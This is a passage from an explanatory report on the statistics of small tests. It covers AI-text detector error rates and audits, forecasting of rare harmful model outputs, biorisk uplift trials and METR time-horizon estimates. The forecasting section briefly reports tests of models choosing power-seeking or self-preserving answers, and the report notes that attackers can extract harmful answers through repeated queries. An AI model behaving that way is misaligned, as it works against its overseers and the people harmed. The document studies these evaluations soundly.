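Similarly, within a university, a large sample of native speakers' essays gives an estimate of the error rate for non-native speakers that has a bias of unknown size. Schnell compares Liang's results with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for graduate school, and found no evidence that these detectors put non-native writers at a disadvantage. Schnell sees no contradiction, since a test result applies only to one detector under one set of conditions. Turnitin's own test also found nearly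 equal error rates for English learners and native speakers. The four studies described above all used English texts, so they provide no evidence about a detector's error rate in Spanish or Kazakh.

Separate samples require many essays. A university with four language backgrounds and three types of assignment has 12 combinations. Supporting a claim that the false positive rate is at most 0.5% for each would take 598 human-written essays per combination with no false flags, or 7,176 in all. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of producing no false flags in 598 essays, so about five of the 12 samples would probably contain at least one. Allowing for one error raises the requirement to about 950 essays per combination.

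The tester also has to put writers in the right group. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticize a study by Wang and others for treating authors at American institutions as native speakers, although many such authors grew up or trained elsewhere. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of native speakers' texts and 9% of non-native speakers' texts, and a quarter of the "native" group are really non-native speakers. The measured rate for that group would be 3%, so the gap would appear to be six points instead of eight. Testing more people sorted the same way would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

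### Is some error unavoidable?

Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that better engineering cannot remove all false accusations. The argument uses the total variation distance, *d*, between one student's writing and an AI's output. This is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that the student would write a text in the set and the chance that the AI would generate one. It equals one minus the overlap that Schnell describes, so 0 means identical writing and 1 means no text in common.

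The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The AI's chance of producing one is the true positive rate *t*, and the student's chance is that student's false positive rate *f*. The gap between them cannot exceed *d*, so

*f* ≥ *t* − *d*

If the detector catches 80% of AI text, a student whose writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI text faces a false positive rate of at least 75%. If 10% of students are that close, the average rate over all students is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students. If a university allows no student a false positive rate above 1%, and the nearest student is at 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text. The inequality applies however good the software is, but a university can loosen these limits by gathering more evidence, such as drafts, an oral examination or several pieces by the same student.

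The proof is sound, but it does not establish how many students write that much like an AI. Garland says that the figures in the example are illustrative and that nobody has measured them, but considers 5% to 20% of students plausible at diverse universities, partly because the detectors in Liang's study flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays. That is weak support, because a better detector might separate those essays from AI text. Garland makes the same point about estimating the distance. If a classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of student and AI texts, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1, but low accuracy does not prove that the distance is small.

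The near-zero rates in the larger tests are the best evidence against Garland's argument. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram caught at least 97% of the passages from each AI model in the Chicago audit. It flagged none of the human passages, which limits its true false positive rate on such writing to about 0.15%. If a share *q* of those human passages came from writers within 0.05 of the AI, the false positive rate would be at least *q* × (0.97 − 0.05). So *q* is at most about 0.16%, far below the 10% in Garland's example. For that mixture of novels, news and reviews, unavoidable error appears to be very small.

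That estimate doesn't carry over to students writing in a second language, or to AI text that imitates a person. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged no human passages, but it missed about 10% of the style imitations and almost none of the plainly prompted texts. Garland's inequality allows this. When AI writing moves closer to human writing, a seller can keep false positives near zero only by letting more AI text through. A low false positive rate therefore doesn't by itself answer Garland's argument, as Content at Scale's perfect record on human documents illustrates.

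Garland recommends that universities audit a detector by collecting confirmed human work from each group of students and each type of task, running the detector on it, and restricting the detector's use wherever the errors are too high. The protocol does not specify sample sizes. Thirty essays from a group would reveal a false positive rate of 75%, but a detector that wrongly flags 2% of the group's essays has a 55% chance of flagging none of the 30.

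## Can a small test be made to say more?

A university that audits its detector separately for each group of students, as Garland recommends, may find only 30 confirmed human essays from some groups. It can collect more essays or combine the 30 with other information. Each way of combining them relies on an assumption that can't be tested with those essays alone.

### Old writing as a supply of human text

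The easiest extra information to get is writing from before ChatGPT, which is almost certainly human. Isley and colleagues had three years of such writing from applicants to an American master's program. The last application deadline was December 1, 2022, one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each applicant had submitted about five essays of 250 to 500 words. The researchers ran GPTZero and Pangram on all of them and treated every flag as a false positive. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

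| Year | GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | Pangram: "AI" | Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 11.9% |

The study doesn't give the number of applicants per year, but it can be estimated from the standard errors by solving the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n*. The 11.9% has a standard error of 1.1 points, which implies about 870 applicants. The same calculation for the other years, checked against the total of 7,462 applications, gives about 3,900 applicants before ChatGPT and nearly 20,000 essays. GPTZero's strictest setting therefore flagged about 31 honest applicants, or 0.8% (95% range roughly 0.5% to 1.1%), and Pangram's flagged about 13, or 0.3% (roughly 0.2% to 0.6%). Few universities could collect 20,000 supervised essays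 to get ranges that narrow.

The essays also show how strongly false flags cluster by writer, which Epoch AI's clean result could not show. In 2022, Pangram returned "AI" or "Mixed" for 2.8% of essays. If the verdicts on each applicant's five essays were independent, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one flag. If all five essays always got the same verdict, 2.8% would have. The actual figure was 11.9%, which fits a correlation of about 0.06 between verdicts on the same applicant's essays. At that correlation, 300 essays from 30 students count as about 195 independent essays, compared with 55 at a correlation of 0.5. Most of these flags were "Mixed" verdicts on answers to different questions, so flags may cluster more when students write several essays on one topic.

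Old text can stand in for today's only if honest writing has stayed the same, and these essays give some reason to doubt that it has. Pangram's combined rate rose from about 7% to 12% in one year, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. The applicants and their writing may have changed, or some applicants may have used earlier AI tools, although Isley and colleagues assume that such use was negligible. The program also rewrote one of its five essay prompts in 2023. Without that essay, GPTZero's rate for 2022 falls from 1.4% to 0.8%, so much of the measured error came from a prompt that is no longer used.

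Isley and colleagues found no evidence that the false positive rate was higher for international applicants or for those who took an English test. But with only about 31 flagged applicants, they would probably have missed a rate twice as high for the test takers.

Old text is most useful when it comes from the same source as the new text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026) used 30 snapshots of the web from before 2022. The researchers had set the threshold of an open-source detector from Pangram to flag 1% of human benchmark text. It flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. Its errors clustered within sites, which suggests it was reacting to page templates.

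The researchers checked that people had written the old pages by running Pangram's stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of them, and it flagged two. This is good evidence that the pages were human-written, but it doesn't show how either detector treats a page that a person wrote this year.

### Scoring every detector on the same texts

A buyer comparing two detectors can learn more from a small test by giving both the same texts. Suppose the buyer runs both on 500 human essays. Detector A flags 14 and detector B flags 7, including six that A also flags. So A alone flags eight essays and B alone flags one. The other 491 essays get the same verdict from both, so they don't help to tell the detectors apart.

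McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the nine disagreements. If the detectors had equal error rates, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either detector. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would then be 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 3.9%, which is below the usual 5% cutoff. A test that treated the same counts as coming from two separate sets of 500 essays would give 12%.

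The gain from pairing depends on how much the detectors' mistakes overlap. If A and B had flagged no essay in common, the split would have been 14 to 7 and the chance 19%, so pairing would not have helped. Among 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, the web study's two detectors, open Pangram and Binoculars, both flagged 5,278, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. So pairing would do almost nothing for a comparison of those two detectors' false positives.

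Testing both detectors on the same texts would help more when comparing their misses, because AI text that gets past one detector often gets past another. On RAID, the public benchmark, the correlation between the two detectors' verdicts on AI text was 0.27. The correlation between open Pangram and the commercial version was 0.43. If two detectors have similar miss rates, a correlation of 0.43 cuts the number of texts needed to compare them by about 43%.

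McNemar's test also assumes that the essays are independent, so ten essays by one student can't count as ten coin tosses.

The bootstrap can use pairing for any measure, not only yes-or-no counts. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a new text detector with seven others on three benchmarks. GEN and HART each had 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts, and DetectRL-X had 6,000 of each. The researchers drew 2,000 resamples of each benchmark and scored all eight detectors on the same documents in each resample.

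After doing this, they reported a separate range for each detector, which loses the advantage. This did not affect their main claim, because on GEN the new detector's AUC was 94.2% (range 93.4% to 94.9%), while the best of the others reached 68.5%.

Comparing detectors on the same resamples matters when their scores are close. On HART, Binoculars scored 91.1% and Fast-DetectGPT scored 90.8%, with ranges that overlap almost completely. Each score has a standard error of about 0.57 points, so if the scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.8. But both detectors run on the same pair of language models and probably do well and badly on the same documents. If their scores had a correlation of 0.95 across resamples, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.18. The researchers could find out how uncertain the difference is by calculating it within each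 resample and reporting the range of the results.

Resampling can only reuse the documents already in the test. Tang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 2,000 human texts from GEN, then applied the same threshold to all three benchmarks. Binoculars flagged 3.8% of new human texts from GEN but 30.2% of those from DetectRL-X, a difference that resampling the GEN texts could not have revealed.

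### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Even when a test finds no errors, its scores show how close the detector came to making one. If the highest of 10,000 non-matching scores is far below the threshold, the system is probably safer than one whose highest score is just below it. The rule of three gives both systems the same upper limit on their error rate, about 1 in 3,300.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024), a standard from two international standards bodies, explains how to use this information for systems that check identity. Its example of the need is a false match rate of one in a million. Measuring that to within 30% takes 30 million comparisons, and typically several thousand people. The method comes from engineers who estimate the chance of winds or tsunamis larger than any on record. One version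 works like this:

1. Choose a high cutoff *μ* and keep only the scores above it.
2. Fit a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to them. It has a scale *σ*, which measures how far scores spread above the cutoff, and a shape *ξ*, which measures how slowly the tail dies away.
3. Compare the curve with the real scores on a plot, and choose another cutoff if they disagree.
4. Follow the curve out to the threshold *s*, beyond the highest score in the test, and read off the rate.

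In the last step, the rate is

Pr(score > *s*) = (share of scores above *μ*) × [1 + *ξ*(*s* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)

When *ξ* is zero, the bracketed part becomes e^(−(*s* − *μ*)/*σ*), an exponential decline. If *ξ* is negative, scores have an upper limit.

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 comparisons between strangers' voices, 100 of them score above 50, and the best fit to those 100 scores is *ξ* = 0 and *σ* = 5. The bank wants the false match rate at a threshold of 85, which no stranger has reached. With 100 scores, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1, so values from −0.2 to 0.2 are plausible. The table shows the false match rate for different values of *ξ*, each with the *σ* that best fits the same scores.

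| Shape *ξ* | Scale *σ* | False match rate at a threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6.0 | zero, since no score can exceed 80 |
| −0.1 | 5.5 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 0 | 5.0 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1 in 16,000 |

The method does help, since even the worst row is about five times better than the rule of three could support. But the true rate could be seven times higher than the best estimate of 1 in 110,000, so a bank that quoted only that estimate would greatly overstate what it knows.

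All the rows also assume one smooth tail. ISO/IEC warns that twins and siblings can produce a small second peak among the highest scores. If one comparison in 50,000 is between identical twins whose voices always match, the true rate is at least 1 in 50,000, more than twice the best estimate. A test of 10,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of including no twins, in which case neither the curve nor the plot shows anything wrong. The standard recommends separate estimates for groups that differ significantly, but testers can make them only for groups they have noticed. Cloned voices produce another such peak, and a sample of strangers contains no clones.

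Text detectors can have a second peak too. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, GPTZero gave about 14 of 1,992 human passages its highest possible score. A curve fitted to the scores just below the maximum would have predicted hardly any.

### Borrowing from other data

A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior. For an error rate, the convenient prior is a Beta distribution with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like *a* errors and *b* correct verdicts seen before the test. After *x* errors in *n* essays, the updated distribution is

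Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), with an average of (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose the university has 100 new essays that students wrote under supervision. One analyst starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every false positive rate as equally likely. Another knows that the detector flagged 0.5% of the university's old essays and gives that result the weight of 400 new essays, however many old ones there are. This analyst starts from Beta(2, 398).

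| Starting point | After 0 flags in 100: average | 95% upper limit | After 3 flags in 100: average | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Beta(2, 398) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

If none of the 100 essays are flagged, only the second analyst can claim a false positive rate below 1%. Both analysts saw the same 100 essays, but four fifths of the second analyst's evidence is the old essays. If students' writing has changed and the true rate is now 3%, the most likely result is three flags, and with that result the second analyst would still put the rate below 1.8%. Counting the old essays as 400 is a judgment about how similar old and new essays are, and the 100 new essays provide little evidence about whether it is right.

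A hierarchical model reduces the guesswork by learning from several groups at once how much they differ. It treats each group's rate as a draw from a shared distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. A small group's estimate then moves toward the overall rate *g*:

estimate = (*x* + *m* *g*)/(*n* + *m*)

Here *m* is large when the groups look alike. If a detector flags two of 30 essays by one group of students, the group's raw rate is 6.7%. If the overall rate is 1%, the estimate for the group is 2.3% when *m* is 100 and 5.3% when *m* is 10.

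On average over many groups, such estimates are closer to the truth than the raw rates, because two flags in 30 are often bad luck. They are least accurate for a small group that the detector really does treat differently, which is the most important kind of group for a fairness audit to find. A university with four language backgrounds also has only four observations for estimating how much backgrounds differ.

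The web study pooled its evidence on misses in this way. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the AI text in each English benchmark, and the model included that variation in its uncertainty. For other languages the researchers had only one benchmark, on which the detector caught 36.3% of the AI text. They used that figure for every non-English page, although 55.5% of those pages are in languages that none of their validation sets cover.

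### From flags to the share of AI text

Many people run detectors to learn how much AI text a collection contains, without accusing anyone. The flagged share isn't the answer, because it includes false positives and leaves out misses. If *π* is the true share of AI text, the flagged share *q* is *πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*, with *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. Solving for *π* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from screening for disease:

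*π* = (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

Suppose the university's detector flags 5% of 10,000 essays and catches 90% of AI text. If its false positive rate is zero, 5.6% of the essays are AI-written. If the rate is 3%, the share is 2.3%. A test on 100 human essays with no false positives cannot distinguish these cases, so the university doesn't know its AI share to within a factor of two. The sampling error in the 5% is only about 0.4 percentage points either way, so screening another 10,000 essays would hardly help. Testing the detector on 200 more human essays, if it flagged none, would narrow the range to between 4.5% and 5.6%.

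Misses matter more when AI text is common. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays, and its false positive rate on the older essays was at most 0.3%. The corrected share of AI-written essays is about 33% if GPTZero catches 90% of them and about 42% if it catches 70%. Isley and colleagues could not measure which catch rate is closer, because nobody knows which applicants used AI.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* is an attempt to carry both uncertainties through to the final number. The researchers scored 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web between 2019 and August 2026. Their model estimates the AI share and the detectors' error rates together, using pages from before 2022 for false positives and the benchmarks for misses. It lets false positive rates differ by language, page length, type of site and how widely other sites link to the site, and lets both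 error rates shift once after 2021. The researchers then estimated the AI share from thousands of plausible combinations of these quantities.

The correction is large. Before 2022, about a quarter of the pages were bilingual and nearly two fifths were only in English. At the false positive rates above, those two groups alone would have made the web look almost 9% AI-generated before there was much AI text on it. For August 2026, the model's estimate of the AI-generated share is about 24%, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 22.9% to 24.4%.

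That interval looks too narrow. The study's diagnostics imply that, in the fitted model, open Pangram catches at least 97% of AI text on English pages before any shift, near the top of the benchmark range. The model estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages contain AI text, give or take 0.6 points. If the detector caught 72%, as it did on RAID, the same flags would imply that roughly 45% of those pages contain AI text. The researchers acknowledge that after 2021 only their prior can separate changes in the detector's sensitivity from changes in the amount of AI text.

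The model also assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, and the researchers expect overlap between those misses to bias the estimated AI share downward. It doesn't account for similarities between pages on the same site. This omission probably makes the interval even narrower, as it would with several essays by one author.

Other estimates of AI text online are less careful. Of the seven earlier studies the researchers compare, three report no uncertainty. The firm Graphite found that nearly half of a sample of English articles were mainly AI-generated. Dolezal and colleagues found that about 35% of new English pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The third is a Pew Research Center study of English pages. Graphite corrected for false positives, and the other two corrected for neither false positives nor false negatives.

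Pew sampled 10,000 pages from each snapshot, so if it had flagged 10% of them, the sampling error would be only 0.6 points either way. Pew also used the open Pangram detector. With the web study's false positive rate of 4.5%, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of about 6% if the detector catches 97% of AI text and 8% if it catches 72%.

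## Do AI safety evaluations draw the same conclusions from too few trials?

Developers and outside groups test AI models before and after release to see whether the models behave dangerously or help people do dangerous things. The results influence whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds. Many of these evaluations involve a few hundred prompts, a few dozen people or a handful of long tasks, so they have the same statistical problems as tests of text detectors.

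### A thousand clean answers

If a company asks its model 1,000 dangerous questions and the model refuses them all, the true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.3%, by the rule of three. Over ten million similar requests, that rate would produce about 30,000 harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the test 90% of the time and give 1,000 harmful answers on those ten million requests.

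*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Supporting a claim that a model gives fewer than one harmful answer per million queries would take about three million trials with no harmful answers.

The trials also need to use different questions. If a company asks ten questions 100 times each and gets no harmful answers, it has good evidence about those ten questions, but up to 26% of similar questions could still produce harmful answers. Missed harmful answers also weaken the evidence. If the company's grading software catches only half of them, finding none in 1,000 different questions supports an upper limit of 0.6% on their rate, instead of 0.3%.

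### Forecasting failures from a clean test

A refusal shows only what the model did once. If someone asks the same question again, there may be a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It varies greatly between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest values. Their method estimates how high those values will go when far more queries arrive:

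1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test set. For one specific harmful sentence, the model's own word probabilities give *p* directly. For harmful answers in general, the tester has to sample many replies and count.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
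4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line means that −ln *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 would be about 10⁻²·⁷. The last column shows the result if the riskiest of the 1,000 queries is about three times less risky.

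| Number of queries | Riskiest query | Riskiest query, with a lower second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 340 |

A threefold difference in one measurement becomes nearly a sixfold difference in the forecast. Fitting the line to ten scores instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries are in the test set.

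To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Those large misses must involve tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they falsely reassure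 a company.

The method did better at forecasting how common risky queries are. For queries so rare that the test set wouldn't be expected to contain even one, its estimates were off by a factor of six or seven on average. Jones and colleagues also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. In that test, the frequency estimates were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

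Harm can also become likely over many queries even when each one carries little risk. If users send 500,000 queries and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 99% chance of at least one.

In these experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of up to about 1,000, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on the line staying straight far beyond the range they tested. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study how real attackers change their questions when a model refuses.

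### Eight people in a laboratory, then 153

AI companies also test whether their models help people with little training do dangerous biological work. These "uplift" trials compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants. Those with Claude, Anthropic's model, did no better than those without it, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic concluded that the trial provided no strong evidence either way.

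With four people in each group, the result for a single task would be significant only if everyone with AI succeeded and everyone without it failed. Even if AI raised the chance of success from 25% to 75%, this result would occur only 10% of the time. And if most people in the internet group succeed, there is almost no room for AI to help.

Other early laboratory studies were also small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, was a pilot that compared beginners with and without AI.

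Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to the two conditions. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks that model steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

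| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (about 0.97 to 1.60) |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (about 1.02 to 1.60) |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

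The main result is imprecise because only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, a ratio of about 2.1. Outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios fall inside the range for the main result, so the trial can't rule out a relative effect as large as the one it was designed to find.

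The result does rule out the absolute success rates that people expected, since four successes among 77 people fit a true rate between 1.4% and 12.8%, well below 27%. Whether the absolute rate or the relative increase matters more depends on the question. Few novices with mid-2025 models could have finished this work in eight weeks, but someone worried about the total number of people who could do it would still want to know whether AI doubles that number.

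Hong and colleagues say the trial was underpowered, calculating that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take about 400 people in each group, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates.

The researchers also measured partial progress, which gave them more information from the same participants. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step, and the AI group finished cell culture about six days earlier on average. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. The significant result for regular attenders also needs caution, because it leaves out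 25 people and access to AI may have affected who kept coming.

The researchers' conclusion that AI "did not substantially increase" completion fits the absolute rates, but it is not evidence that AI had no effect.

### Why a smaller study found a larger effect

The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Ten participants had non-scientific backgrounds and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most of them did one coding task each.

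Sample size can't explain the difference between the two studies. A smaller study is more likely to miss a real effect, yet the smaller of these two found a large one. The studies tested different tasks, answering questions on a screen in one and lab work in the other. In the lab study, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the on-screen study, AI models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

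Anthropic's trials of written plans for acquiring a biological weapon had only eight to ten people per group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists one such trial at Anthropic and none at six other AI companies. A trial this small can still find a large effect. With nine people per group, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, but would usually miss one half that size. Participants with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet. Anthropic notes that a written plan leaves out practical skills and access to materials, and a trial with more people writing plans would have the same limitation.

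### How long a task can an AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on each task, most of which involve software, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. People use the results to forecast AI progress and judge how close models are to doing AI research themselves.

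The estimates for the strongest models depend on a small number of long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that human completion times are guessed instead of measured more often for long tasks than for shorter ones.

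A simplified example shows why the range is so wide and lopsided. Suppose a model completes six of ten tasks that take a person 12 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. Its horizon is then 12 hours multiplied by its odds of success on the 12-hour tasks. Six successes in ten give odds of 1.5 and a horizon of 18 hours. But that result is consistent with any true success rate from 26% to 88%, which means odds from 0.36 to 7.2 and a horizon from about 4 to 87 hours. METR's fit also uses shorter tasks, which narrow the range but provide little information about where a strong model starts to fail.

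In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would need many more tasks. To support a claim of 99% success at even one task length, a model would have to complete 299 different tasks without a failure, which is more than the set contains.

The shape of the fitted curve matters too. *How to game the METR plot*, which objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from "just 14 samples", gives an early example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it had completed none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. For more recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

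*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

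The human times are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the ranges for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

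The rate of progress is much better supported. In every version of that reanalysis, the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. But the doubling time could be distorted if METR had hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, because their faster times would make only the long tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this happened without more data from METR.

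In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar". The longer tasks address the gap at the top of the range, but the open-ended ones add a new source of uncertainty because their results depend on human judges.

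### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Evaluators can easily run the same task again, which detector testers can't do with a student's essay. How much this helps depends on what they want to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind.

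Let *B* be the variance in success rates between questions, *W* the average variance between runs on the same question, *n* the number of questions and *K* the number of runs on each. For questions drawn at random,

- variance of the benchmark accuracy estimate = *W*/(*nK*)
- variance of the generalized accuracy estimate = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

METR's data on OpenAI's GPT-5 show how large *B* can be. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If there are 30 such tasks, split evenly among these three groups, and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the mixed ones, then *B* is 1/6 and *W* is 1/12.

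| Runs per task | Total runs | Margin for these 30 tasks | Margin for all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | ±10 points | ±18 points |
| 6 | 180 | ±4 points | ±15 points |
| 100 | 3,000 | ±1 point | ±15 points |

Going from six runs to 100 makes the score on the 30 tasks very precise but barely improves the estimate for other tasks of the same kind. The design effect applies here too, with tasks in place of students. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

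Keller and colleagues also propose a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI's ability and each question's difficulty. In tests on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions, as it does when a university combines small groups of students. The model can flag a question that looks unusual, but it can't make up for kinds of questions that the benchmark lacks.

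Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), an earlier paper from Anthropic, recommended similar basic practices, including reporting standard errors, accounting for related questions and comparing models question by question.

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how a model fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a draft on benchmark testing, describes running 14 models five times on each task. The models often gave different results on the same task under the same conditions, and their reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. The comment recommends that evaluators report worst outcomes as well as averages.

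Two models with the same average rate of harmful answers can pose different risks. One might give a harmful answer to 1% of questions every time, and another might give a harmful answer to any question 1% of the time. A single run of 1,000 questions would produce about ten harmful answers from each. With the first model, the company can identify and fix the questions that fail, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. With the second, an attacker can get a harmful answer to any question by asking it enough times.

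### Catching a model in a lie

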